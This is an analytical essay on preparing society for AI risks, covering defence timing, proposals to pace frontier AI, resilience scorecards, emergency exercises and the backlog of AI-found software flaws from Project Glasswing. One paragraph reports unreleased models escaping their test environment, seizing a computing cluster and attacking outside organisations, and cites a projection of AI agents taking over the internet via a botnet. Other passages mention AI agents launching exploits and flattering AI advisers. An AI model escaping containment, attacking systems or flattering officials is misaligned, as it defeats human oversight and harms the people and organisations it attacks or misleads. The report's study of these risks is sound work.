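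Human trials and regulatory approval would likewise delay new drugs, as MacAskill told 80,000 Hours. When his interviewer asked whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts, MacAskill thought this was unlikely to give politicians anything close to the time they would need.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country with a 20% chance of winning and then controlling everything would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources. Both options give it 20% on average, so the preference depends on each additional share being worth less than the one before. If the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The favourite, with an 80% chance, would gain too, since its guarantee is worth √0.8, or about 0.89, and its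 gamble is worth 0.8. Once the race is over, the winner has everything and can only lose by sharing.

The winner would have the same incentive to break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it is very hard to make such promises credible, though they hope AI could help. Agreements within a country look more practical, because courts and legislatures already exist to enforce them. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules that stop one person or a tiny group from taking control of the government. Once some people expect to gain that control, they would have a reason to oppose those rules.

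Finally, early work can change when AI help arrives, what it is like and who gets it. Collecting good data on a problem could let developers train a useful system months sooner, perhaps early enough to help before the threat arrives. Government rules on purchasing and data privacy delay officials' use of AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the strongest publicly available models. Even with access, officials might not take good advice. They can already consult impartial experts, but often choose advisers who are loyal or whom they know. An AI adviser trained to flatter would make this worse, and one that only a few leaders could use would make those leaders harder to hold to account.

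This is the most persuasive part of the reply, because even if an aligned superintelligence could solve every problem put to it, someone would still have to be able to ask and be willing to listen.

### Comparing three dates

To decide about a particular threat, compare three dates: when the threat arrives, when AI could build the defence, and when the defence would be in use. A society that waits has the defence in use only after AI has designed it and people have deployed it. A society that starts now has it in use after the lead time, which is the time from starting work on a measure to having it in use. In either case,

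years exposed = date the defence is in use − date the threat arrives

or zero if the defence comes first.

Suppose that a threat will arrive in year 2, that AI will be able to design a defence in year 3, and that deployment takes two years. If society waits for AI, the defence will be in use in year 5, after three years of exposure. If people can build and deploy a defence themselves in three years and start now, it will be in use in year 3, after one year of exposure. If each exposed year carries a 10% chance of disaster, starting now reduces the chance of at least one disaster from about 27% to 10%.

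Work on a defence should start early only if waiting for better AI would leave a period when the threat exists but the defence doesn't, and if starting now would get the defence into use sooner. Preparing for nanotechnology probably fails the first test, because powerful AI should arrive before the threat does. Searching for drugs without AI often fails the second, because AI may find them sooner even if its search starts later.

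In this example, people would have had to start a year ago to avoid all exposure. Each further year of delay adds a year of exposure until year 2, when starting would do no better than waiting for AI. An official who spends two years studying whether to act therefore ends up with the same exposure as one who decides now to wait.

People can also do part of the job early by arranging the legal approvals, factories and trained staff for a defence that AI will design later. If that cut deployment from two years to six months, the defence would be in use midway between year 3 and year 4, leaving a year and a half of exposure. This is nearly as good as building the whole defence now, and it might cost much less.

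Nobody knows these dates exactly, and using an average for each can mislead. Suppose the threat is equally likely to arrive in year 2 or year 10. A defence in use in year 5 would be ahead of the average arrival date, year 6, but would still leave a 50% chance of three exposed years, or one and a half on average. Starting now reduces that average to half a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly write that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the door. They also propose agreeing in advance on an event that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A government could tie emergency measures to such an event, but only if the measures have short lead times.

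For software, one threat may be close. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. That September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a similar but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, within 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. This is one executive's worry, and he does not show how he reached the dates.

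AI can already help with the defence. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models to find many of them. The remaining work is mostly deployment, so there is little reason to wait for better AI.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, think "patching" is much more difficult in biosecurity than in software (*Should we pace AI self improvement*, a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion). Software defenders can get a new model before attackers do, as they did through Project Glasswing and a 30-day early access programme run by the US government, and use it to repair flaws in advance. In biology, AI can already design working viral genomes, but protective equipment and other safeguards might not be ready in time. Even if an AI designed a perfect mask, someone would still have to manufacture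 and distribute it.

### Whether slowing AI would buy useful time

If the dates are too close together, another option is to slow AI. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

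Amodei (2026) went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law with five parts, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

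The wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

These delays are short compared with a lead time of three years. If a company produced four much more capable models in a row, 90-day waits would add up to 360 days and 14-day waits to 56. Those totals are upper limits, because older models could continue the research during each wait. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A two-week wait would remove only a small part of that acceleration.

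Longer delays would not necessarily help either. The table shows two slowdowns applied to the same hypothetical threat. In both cases, an AI-designed defence takes two years to deploy, and a defence that people start building now takes three years to be ready.

| AI progress | Threat arrives | AI can design the defence | Years exposed if society waits | Years exposed if work starts now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
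| No slowdown | Year 2 | Year 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One-year pause | Year 3 | Year 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Half speed | Year 4 | Year 6 | 4 | 0 |

A pause in AI progress delays the threat and the AI-designed defence equally, so a society that waits gains nothing. If progress instead continues at half speed, the gap between the threat and the defence widens, and a society that waits is exposed for longer. Only a society that starts work now benefits from the extra time. The table also applies only if the threat comes from AI. Slowing AI would not delay a natural pandemic, but it could delay the tools for fighting one.

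The case for slowing AI depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also mentions more time for public debate as a benefit, but gives it much less attention.

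Anthropic's delay fits this pattern. According to Parekh, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. This is evidence that a company can use a delay well, but most of the benefit is a higher chance of alignment and better security at one company. It is not evidence that hospitals or health ministries would use the time.

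Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, also considers time for alignment research the most compelling reason for a pause, but he doubts that a pause would automatically give society useful time to adapt. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have been slow to act on climate change, and he fears that AI may look more like climate change: diffuse, politically contested, and gradual at first, then sudden. Two examples can't show how governments would respond to AI, but they suggest that urgency matters as much as time. A slowdown might reduce that urgency by making AI seem less alarming.

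Barak sees other difficulties with a pause. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, they might compete harder for customers before the pause ended. Countries could race to do research just below whatever threshold the rules set. Inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and a company might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. He still wants a verified pause to be an option.

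MacAskill recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, and he and Moorhouse describe three ways to do it. Democratic countries could build a large lead and use some of it to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. Governments could require safety tests before release, though this would probably need an international agreement, because countries without such rules would otherwise gain an advantage. Or developers could start the explosion earlier by making algorithms more efficient now, which would leave less room for sudden improvement later. Starting earlier might lower the peak speed, but it would also bring some threats forward, which would hurt a society that needs three years to build its defence, as in the example above.

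Fist and Khan answer Barak's doubt more directly. If pacing ever became necessary, they would define it as moving people and computing power out of the riskiest automated AI research and into safety, resilience and wider use of existing AI, with cyberdefence and biodefence among their examples. The slowdown would then free resources for some of the preparation, but organisations outside the AI companies would still have to handle deployment. Fist and Khan also acknowledge that they have not settled how much the government should direct the money and computing power.

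According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Anyone estimating the three dates should therefore assume for now that AI will not slow down, and start any measure that already needs more time than is left.

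## Measuring how prepared a society is

A government with trained staff and working backups can start using a new defence much sooner than one whose preparations exist mainly on paper, but outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but those tests do not measure how well a country could withstand misuse. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this for individual countries. The framework is meant for governments deciding what to strengthen and for AI developers, who might make a model refuse more requests in countries with weak cyber defences.

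### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

The framework has three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a particular harm, such as heavy reliance on online banking. Coping capacity covers the resources and systems that help people absorb, respond to and recover from a shock in its immediate aftermath, such as a national cyber incident response team. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that lower the risk over the medium to long term, such as training more security specialists. It also includes lasting changes to the system itself, such as using AI to find and repair flaws across government software.

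These categories overlap. The framework counts hospital beds per person under vulnerability, although hospitals also need beds to cope. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. That would have been more precise, but they thought it would be difficult to put into practice. No country goes through an epidemic without responding, so this harm can't be observed directly.

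To choose indicators, an assessor first picks a risk and sketches the chain of events that would lead to harm. The assessor then decides which conditions in each category would affect that chain and finds a measurable proxy for each. For a biological attack, the population's general health matters, and infant mortality can serve as a proxy for it. The data can come from official statistics, questionnaires that officials or outside experts fill in, or a mixture.

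Some of these stand-ins are weak. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the number of cybersecurity professionals by counting developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Australia has 1.8 million of these developers, most of whom presumably do not work in security. Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as only indicative, and want later versions of the framework to give the evidence for each one.

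The researchers tried the framework on Australia but did not attempt an overall score. Their main difficulty was that nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. For example, Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, but this does not show whether either number would be adequate in an attack. They also could not say how much weight each indicator deserves or how the indicators affect one another. They recommend treating the results as a preliminary input to a fuller assessment.

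The framework also assesses a country at a single moment, so a country could keep the same score while becoming much less safe. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task a model can complete would grow almost sixfold between one annual assessment and the next.

The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues left out loss of control over AI because the definitions were too undeveloped. In the two-case test, a good score is therefore mainly evidence of preparedness for misuse, which can happen even if alignment succeeds. Some of that preparedness should also help if alignment fails. For example, a hospital that can restore its records after a criminal attack can probably restore them after an attack by a rogue model, if the model has not also reached the backups.

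### A scorecard for cyberattacks on the UK government

The British government's computer systems are a useful example because independent reviewers have examined some of them. The figures below come from the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) and the accompanying press release, *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*.

| Category | Indicator | Figure | Decision it would inform |
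|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Outdated ("legacy") IT systems still in use | At least 228 in March 2024; the government does not know how vulnerable they are | Which systems to inspect, isolate or replace first |
| Coping capacity | Quality of response planning for critical systems | Low in 2024, after reviews of 58 systems | Which departments should rehearse working without their computers |
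| Adaptive capacity | Cybersecurity posts that are vacant or have temporary staff | One in three in 2023–24 | Whether to raise pay, train recruits or share specialists between departments |

Staffing could go in either of the last two rows, since the framework counts existing professionals as coping capacity and the supply of future ones as adaptive capacity. Nobody can say whether the 228 systems in the first row are an alarming number without knowing how many systems the government has in total and what those 228 do, which might be anything from paying pensions to booking meeting rooms.

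A scorecard is more useful if officials agree beforehand what result would change their decision. For instance, they might agree that any department unable to restore benefit payments within three days will get money for backups before anything else. If they would fund the backups whatever the result, they needn't pay to measure. They would also need newer figures, because all three of these predate the AI hacking results of 2026.

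### How measurement goes wrong

It is easier to count a society's plans than to measure how well it will perform in a crisis. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), a peer recalled an official saying that other governments regarded Britain's risk assessment as a gold standard. The assessment put a pandemic in the highest category of risk, but the expected pandemic was influenza. Peers heard that the estimate for a coronavirus pandemic was up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died. Researchers have also compared international preparedness scores with what happened during COVID-19, and found that public trust mattered as well as planning.

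Australian data show, on a smaller scale, how plans and index scores can overstate preparedness. Australia has had a national health plan for chemical and biological incidents since 2018. Yet a 2019 study found that the military's health command had run no course on the subject since 2012, and in a later survey only two of six Queensland hospitals had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the past year. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index in 2024, but only 15% of the country's government entities met the cybersecurity practices required of them that year.

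Outside inspection helps measure how prepared a society is. Britain's National Audit Office, quoted by Poland's state audit office, NIK, describes how 35 government departments assessed 72 of their critical systems and independent reviewers then checked 58 of them. Based on the findings, officials told ministers that the cyber risk to government was "extremely high".

Assessments based on published documents are weaker, because documents can show that a company offers a monitoring tool but not whether its customers have switched it on. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents and tests it on Microsoft's public documents. Here, a product's wide use adds to society's vulnerability, tools for spotting failures add to coping capacity, and limits on risky uses add to adaptive capacity.

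National averages can hide a weak point that many services share. In June 2024, a cyberattack on one supplier of pathology services in south-east London led two National Health Service trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, according to the IET's *UK government faces growing cyber threat*. If ten hospitals each scored 90 out of 100 for security and all depended on a laboratory that scored 20, the average across all eleven would be about 84, but an attack on the laboratory would disrupt all ten hospitals. A scorecard should therefore list shared suppliers separately and report the worst score among them.

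Targets create another problem, because people whose budgets or reputations depend on a number will look for the easiest way to improve it. The Global Health Security Index, which supplied much of the Australian data, gives full marks for epidemiology staff to any country with one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. A country of 20 million can meet this standard with 100 people, whether or not they have ever worked on an outbreak. A target for patching times could similarly encourage a team to fix easy flaws quickly and leave difficult ones.

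Targets for fewer reported incidents can do harm, because a ministry could meet them by looking less carefully. About 30.5% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported cyber incidents, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. The Australian businesses may have suffered more attacks, or they may have been better at noticing them.

### Exercises and stress tests

Good results are harder to fake in a practical test, such as switching off an organisation's power. In an exercise, people act out their response to an imagined emergency. In a stress test, an organisation puts its systems under severe conditions, real or simulated, to find out where they stop working. Both can measure performance, such as how many hours a hospital took to restore its records.

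In autumn 2025, Britain ran Exercise Pegasus, a simulated pandemic involving every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency planners. Its three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence of the disease, its containment and the reduction of its effects (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026, a minister told the Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, would follow that summer and that the government would publish the findings in winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Early findings had already gone into the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. The full report would come more than a year after the first three phases, which is a long time if the threat is changing as quickly as AI.

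Pegasus tested the response to one emergency. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (16 November 2026) finds that British plans typically cover a power cut, a cyberattack or a biochemical hazard separately, and do not cover several emergencies at once or one that sets off another. Scottish Legal News' *Lord’s committee warns of UK’s grave unreadiness for emergencies* quotes the committee's chair, Baroness Coussins, on how a cyberattack could lead to a power cut, then a transport shutdown, then empty shelves.

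Testing for each emergency separately can miss weaknesses that appear only when emergencies coincide. Suppose a hospital has enough generator fuel for two days and receives a delivery every day. It passes a power-cut exercise because the fuel lorries arrive, and a cyberattack exercise because the mains electricity stays on. If one attack disables both the mains electricity and the fuel company's ordering system for five days, the hospital loses power on the third day.

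Similarly, after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Ten types of emergency make 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three, too many for anyone to rehearse them all. Planners would do better to look for things that many plans depend on, such as fuel deliveries or mobile phones, and design exercises in which those fail. To do this, they have to read one another's plans. The committee found dozens of British committees, strategies and frameworks on resilience. Most are not connected to each other, and there is a great deal of overlap and little consistency among them.

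The committee recommends legally requiring companies and public services to run routine stress tests. Private firms own 80% of the country's critical infrastructure, according to Coussins, so exercises confined to government would miss most of it. The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) says the tests should cross sectors and a single national strategy should have measurable objectives. The committee also wants the National Exercising Programme to test interconnected risks, according to *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026), a consultant's summary of the findings.

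Companies could also game a legal duty to run exercises, because a company that writes its own test can choose an easy scenario. Regulators could prevent this by setting the scenarios and keeping some details secret until the day of the exercise. Even then, an exercise can only test what its designers think of. Before Covid-19, for example, Britain's planners had expected an influenza pandemic.

The committee also wants the government to publish Britain's performance against seven NATO requirements for civil preparedness, which the country accepted in 2016. *Prepare, protect, prevail* (2026) announced in September that NATO had published the requirements. Publishing Britain's performance would give outsiders a common baseline, which Gandhi and colleagues lacked. But outsiders would learn little if the government reported only that it had a plan for each requirement, without any test results.

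The committee's inquiry drew on witnesses, written evidence and visits as well as a simulation, so it is better evidence that the plans do not fit together than it is of how Britain would perform in a crisis.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

Bengio and colleagues judge that current efforts to build resilience against AI risks are uneven and largely untested. They sort the measures by the four parts of resilience. For cyberattacks, requiring a second proof of identity at login is resistance, dividing a network so that an infection cannot spread is absorption, offline backups help with recovery, and incentives to invest in security are a form of adaptation.

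Bengio and colleagues describe cybersecurity incident response protocols, which set out who does what after an attack, as relatively mature. Tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness against AI risks in particular. Research on disasters, climate and health does suggest that building resilience reduces vulnerability and improves recovery, so the measures are reasonable to try. Bengio and colleagues describe building resilience as a repeated cycle of forecasting, piloting and evaluating, followed by tracking outcomes once the measures are in use.

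Organisations may not use a mature protocol well. The National Audit Office found response planning at a low level across British government departments, although better methods already existed. This is partly good news, because those departments can copy what works elsewhere.

The protocols may also need to change. Bengio and colleagues published their assessment in February 2026, before any model had completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks. A protocol that gives managers a day to meet and decide would be too slow against an attacker like GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed the hardest of these attacks in about five hours. A timed exercise would reveal this problem before a real attack did.

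## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

Software security is easier to measure than most societal conditions, because developers publish numbered records of many of the flaws they fix. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the means of using it. AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster than people repair them.

The most detailed record of this work comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched this early-access programme in April 2026 so that organisations responsible for important software could search it for flaws with the Claude Mythos Preview model. About 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first month or so, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers.

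### From discovery to installation

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview discovered that an attacker could forge the certificates that prove a website belongs to, say, a particular bank. After such a discovery, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is. The finder then discloses it privately to the maintainers, who write and release a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. The wolfSSL maintainers have released a patch, but devices without it remain vulnerable.

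The table shows how far Anthropic's open-source findings had progressed by two dates. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) copied them to a security mailing list. The November figures are the latest from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
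| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Confirming flaws is slow because people do it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six of the total, and judged 94% of them real. That rate makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because it includes flaws already reported by others and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity (2026) checked the records on behalf of the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings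 and accepted one as a vulnerability.

Disclosure is slow partly because maintainers cannot keep up with the reports. They were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of the reviewed findings. Anthropic sent them another 3,225 without outside review, sometimes at their request. Holding reports back also wastes work. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

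The largest drop comes between the report and the patch. In May, Anthropic said that patches were few partly because finders conventionally give developers about 90 days before making a flaw public, and most of that period remained. This explanation is now weaker, because even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those reports would still have been open more than five months later, apart from any duplicates.

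The counts are imprecise. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and at one point the dashboard listed 421 patches while Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reports were duplicates. Even if the true number of patches were twice as high, three quarters of the reports would still be open.

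Installing patches takes months more. The credit rating agency Moody's found that half of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack were still unpatched after 87 days, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Other vulnerabilities took a median of 107 days to patch. The data are from February 2026, before Glasswing began, and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Organisations may have become faster since then, but they also have far more patches to install.

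### How a backlog grows

Suppose researchers disclose 400 flaws a week and maintainers fix 100. The backlog grows by 300 a week, so after ten weeks 3,000 flaws are open. If maintainers work through them in order, a flaw reported then will wait 30 weeks for a patch. The wait passes 90 days in the fifth week, and from then on every new report will reach its publication date before its patch exists.

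Doubling the number of fixes to 200 a week would still leave 2,000 flaws open after ten weeks. It would take 400 fixes a week to stop the backlog from growing, and 700 a week to clear the 3,000 open flaws in another ten weeks. If researchers instead reported only 200 flaws a week, 1,000 reports would be left open, but the other 2,000 flaws would still be in the software, where an attacker could find them independently.

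Sorting by severity helps much more. If only 10% of the flaws are dangerous, 40 dangerous ones arrive each week, and maintainers who can fix 100 a week can handle them all promptly. If half are dangerous, 200 arrive each week and the dangerous ones pile up too. Ratings that exaggerate severity do harm because maintainers who trust them will treat almost everything as urgent.

Glasswing's numbers look worse than the example, though on a smaller scale. Between 22 May and 2 November, the totals grew by about 150 reports and 23 patches a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the open reports, even if no new ones arrived.

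### How many flaws attackers use

Developers and researchers had published 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the number for 2025 (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert*). AI accounts for only part of this increase. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organisations can now issue the official identifiers for vulnerabilities, so they record flaws that would once have gone uncounted.

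Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks on 1,363 of the 100,000, or about 1.4%, as reported in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). VulnCheck also counted 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of the year and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3% (Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That is some evidence against the fear that many more AI discoveries would lead to many more attacks. But attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws, and these counts leave out attacks that nobody has noticed.

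The number of exploited flaws can also rise while the percentage stays low. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of the year's flaws, as Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. VulnCheck's higher percentage comes from a different catalogue of attacks. Yet Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. The monthly number of exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk quadrupled, from just over 2 to more than 9.

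Google also found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI would let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Researchers tend to use AI to search infrastructure and the boundaries that protect sensitive access, where any flaw is likely to be serious, so the difference does not mean that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws.

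Most of the growth in attacks seems to involve flaws that developers have already patched. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and work out how to break into machines that still run the old one. Google's researchers think AI may be making this easier, though they cannot be sure. In February 2026, one group of attackers was using a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more groups were using it within a week. An AI agent had found the flaw. An organisation that took 87 days to install the patch would have been exposed to these groups for nearly all of that time.

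### Outages caused by hurried patches

Organisations could reduce their exposure by patching faster, but doing so may cause outages like those Americans saw in November 2026. Parekh counts seven between 12 and 17 November. Microsoft's email service failed, the aviation authority grounded flights across the country, and Chase customers had trouble accessing their money. United Airlines, Apple, the software company Workday and the National Security Agency's classified network also had problems. Parekh notes that none of the organisations blamed hackers.

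Most of them blamed upgrades that went wrong. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a newspaper report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc could not verify the report. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some of the failures to patches for AI-found flaws. The director of national intelligence said there was no sign that the outages were related. Hurried patching plausibly explains several of them, but investigators have not established the cause of each.

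The number of fixes alone makes it likely that one will break something. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 a year later. Suppose each fix has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important. The chance of at least one such failure is then about 16% with 170 fixes and about 75% with 1,400. If hurried testing doubles the risk of each fix, the chance with 1,400 rises to about 94%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how an organisation can have more outages without becoming more careless.

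Emergency patches are also riskier than ordinary ones. A security executive told The Straits Times that they often change the core of an operating system or network, on which everything else depends, and that companies may install them within hours without the usual tests.

Since attackers use so few flaws, organisations can rush the patches for those and test the rest properly. A two-week test would have been too slow for the BeyondTrust flaw but harmless for most others. However, nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws attackers will choose. An organisation can reduce the risk that an urgent patch breaks something by installing it on a few machines first, watching for problems for some hours, and keeping a way to reverse it.

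### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so an overall increase in capability does not determine which side gains. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines this question by looking at the asymmetries between the two sides. AI may change some of these asymmetries and not others.

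An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Making it easier to search for flaws helps attackers, but it lets a defender check a whole program for the first time. Attackers can also tolerate mistakes. A tool that breaks into one company in ten is valuable to a criminal, but a bank would quickly abandon a repair tool that broke one payment system in ten. Attackers can act at once, while a hospital may need a supplier's approval and a quiet weekend before installing a fix.

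Defenders also have advantages. They can examine their software before anyone else has it, they know how they have configured their networks, and a single patch can protect millions of users. An intruder who gets in must usually take several more steps, and the defender may notice any of them. Tests on whole networks show that AI helps attackers take these steps faster, but defenders can use it to read every log entry that a human team would have skipped.

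Barak's case for the defenders is that when code is almost free to write, companies can fix bugs without giving up new features. Some early support comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, continued fixing will eventually leave attackers little to find.

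Finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them depends on developers removing flaws faster than they add them. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and its developers fix 50 a month and introduce 10. They will have fixed them all in 25 months. If AI helps them write so much new code that they introduce 60 a month, the number of flaws will instead grow by 10 a month. Jørgenrud quotes a Norwegian computing professor who warns against taking people out of software development.

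The case that attackers gain first is compatible with Barak's. Francis deSouza, a Google executive, accepts both, arguing that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever but that the transition creates "a critical window of risk" (deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). Attackers would gain first because defenders have to complete every step from discovery to installation, while attackers need only find a flaw and write an exploit, the two tasks that AI speeds up.

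Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google has seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI developed. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw unknown to the software's developer. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. Markovic (2026) writes in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that in November, Google and its subsidiary Mandiant reported an AI system that exploited patched flaws without human input.

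Glasswing gave defenders a head start that will not last. Poireault reports that the AI Security Institute now estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models at cyber tasks. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May were still unpatched more than five months later. The head start may also help attackers if it ends with most of the reported flaws unpatched, since many attackers will soon have tools that can find the same flaws.

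Garrity thinks the evidence so far favours the defenders. VulnCheck found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as before, even though the number of published flaws had surged. But the median time from publication to a known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, slightly less than organisations typically took to patch. So defenders are probably ahead in finding flaws but falling behind in installing the fixes, which matters more to a hospital with old machines.

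### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies target a particular step, and the quickest don't address flaws that nobody has found yet. The cost estimates in the table are rough.

| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for maintainers | Low, mostly salaries | Months | Indirect |
| Automatic patching | Low per patch, plus testing and outages | Days to weeks | Good for writing patches, mixed for installing them quickly |
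| Memory-safe languages | Modest for new code, high for rewriting old code | Years | Strong, from Android |
| Formal verification | High in the past, now falling | Months to years | Strong for small programs, weak for large systems |

Support for maintainers could reduce the backlog of Glasswing's reports. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort and process reports. Nobody has published a trial of how many more patches such help produces, but the cost need not be large. In the backlog example, maintainers were short by 300 fixes a week. If one paid developer can fix two flaws a week, 150 developers could close that gap. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost $22.5 million a year.

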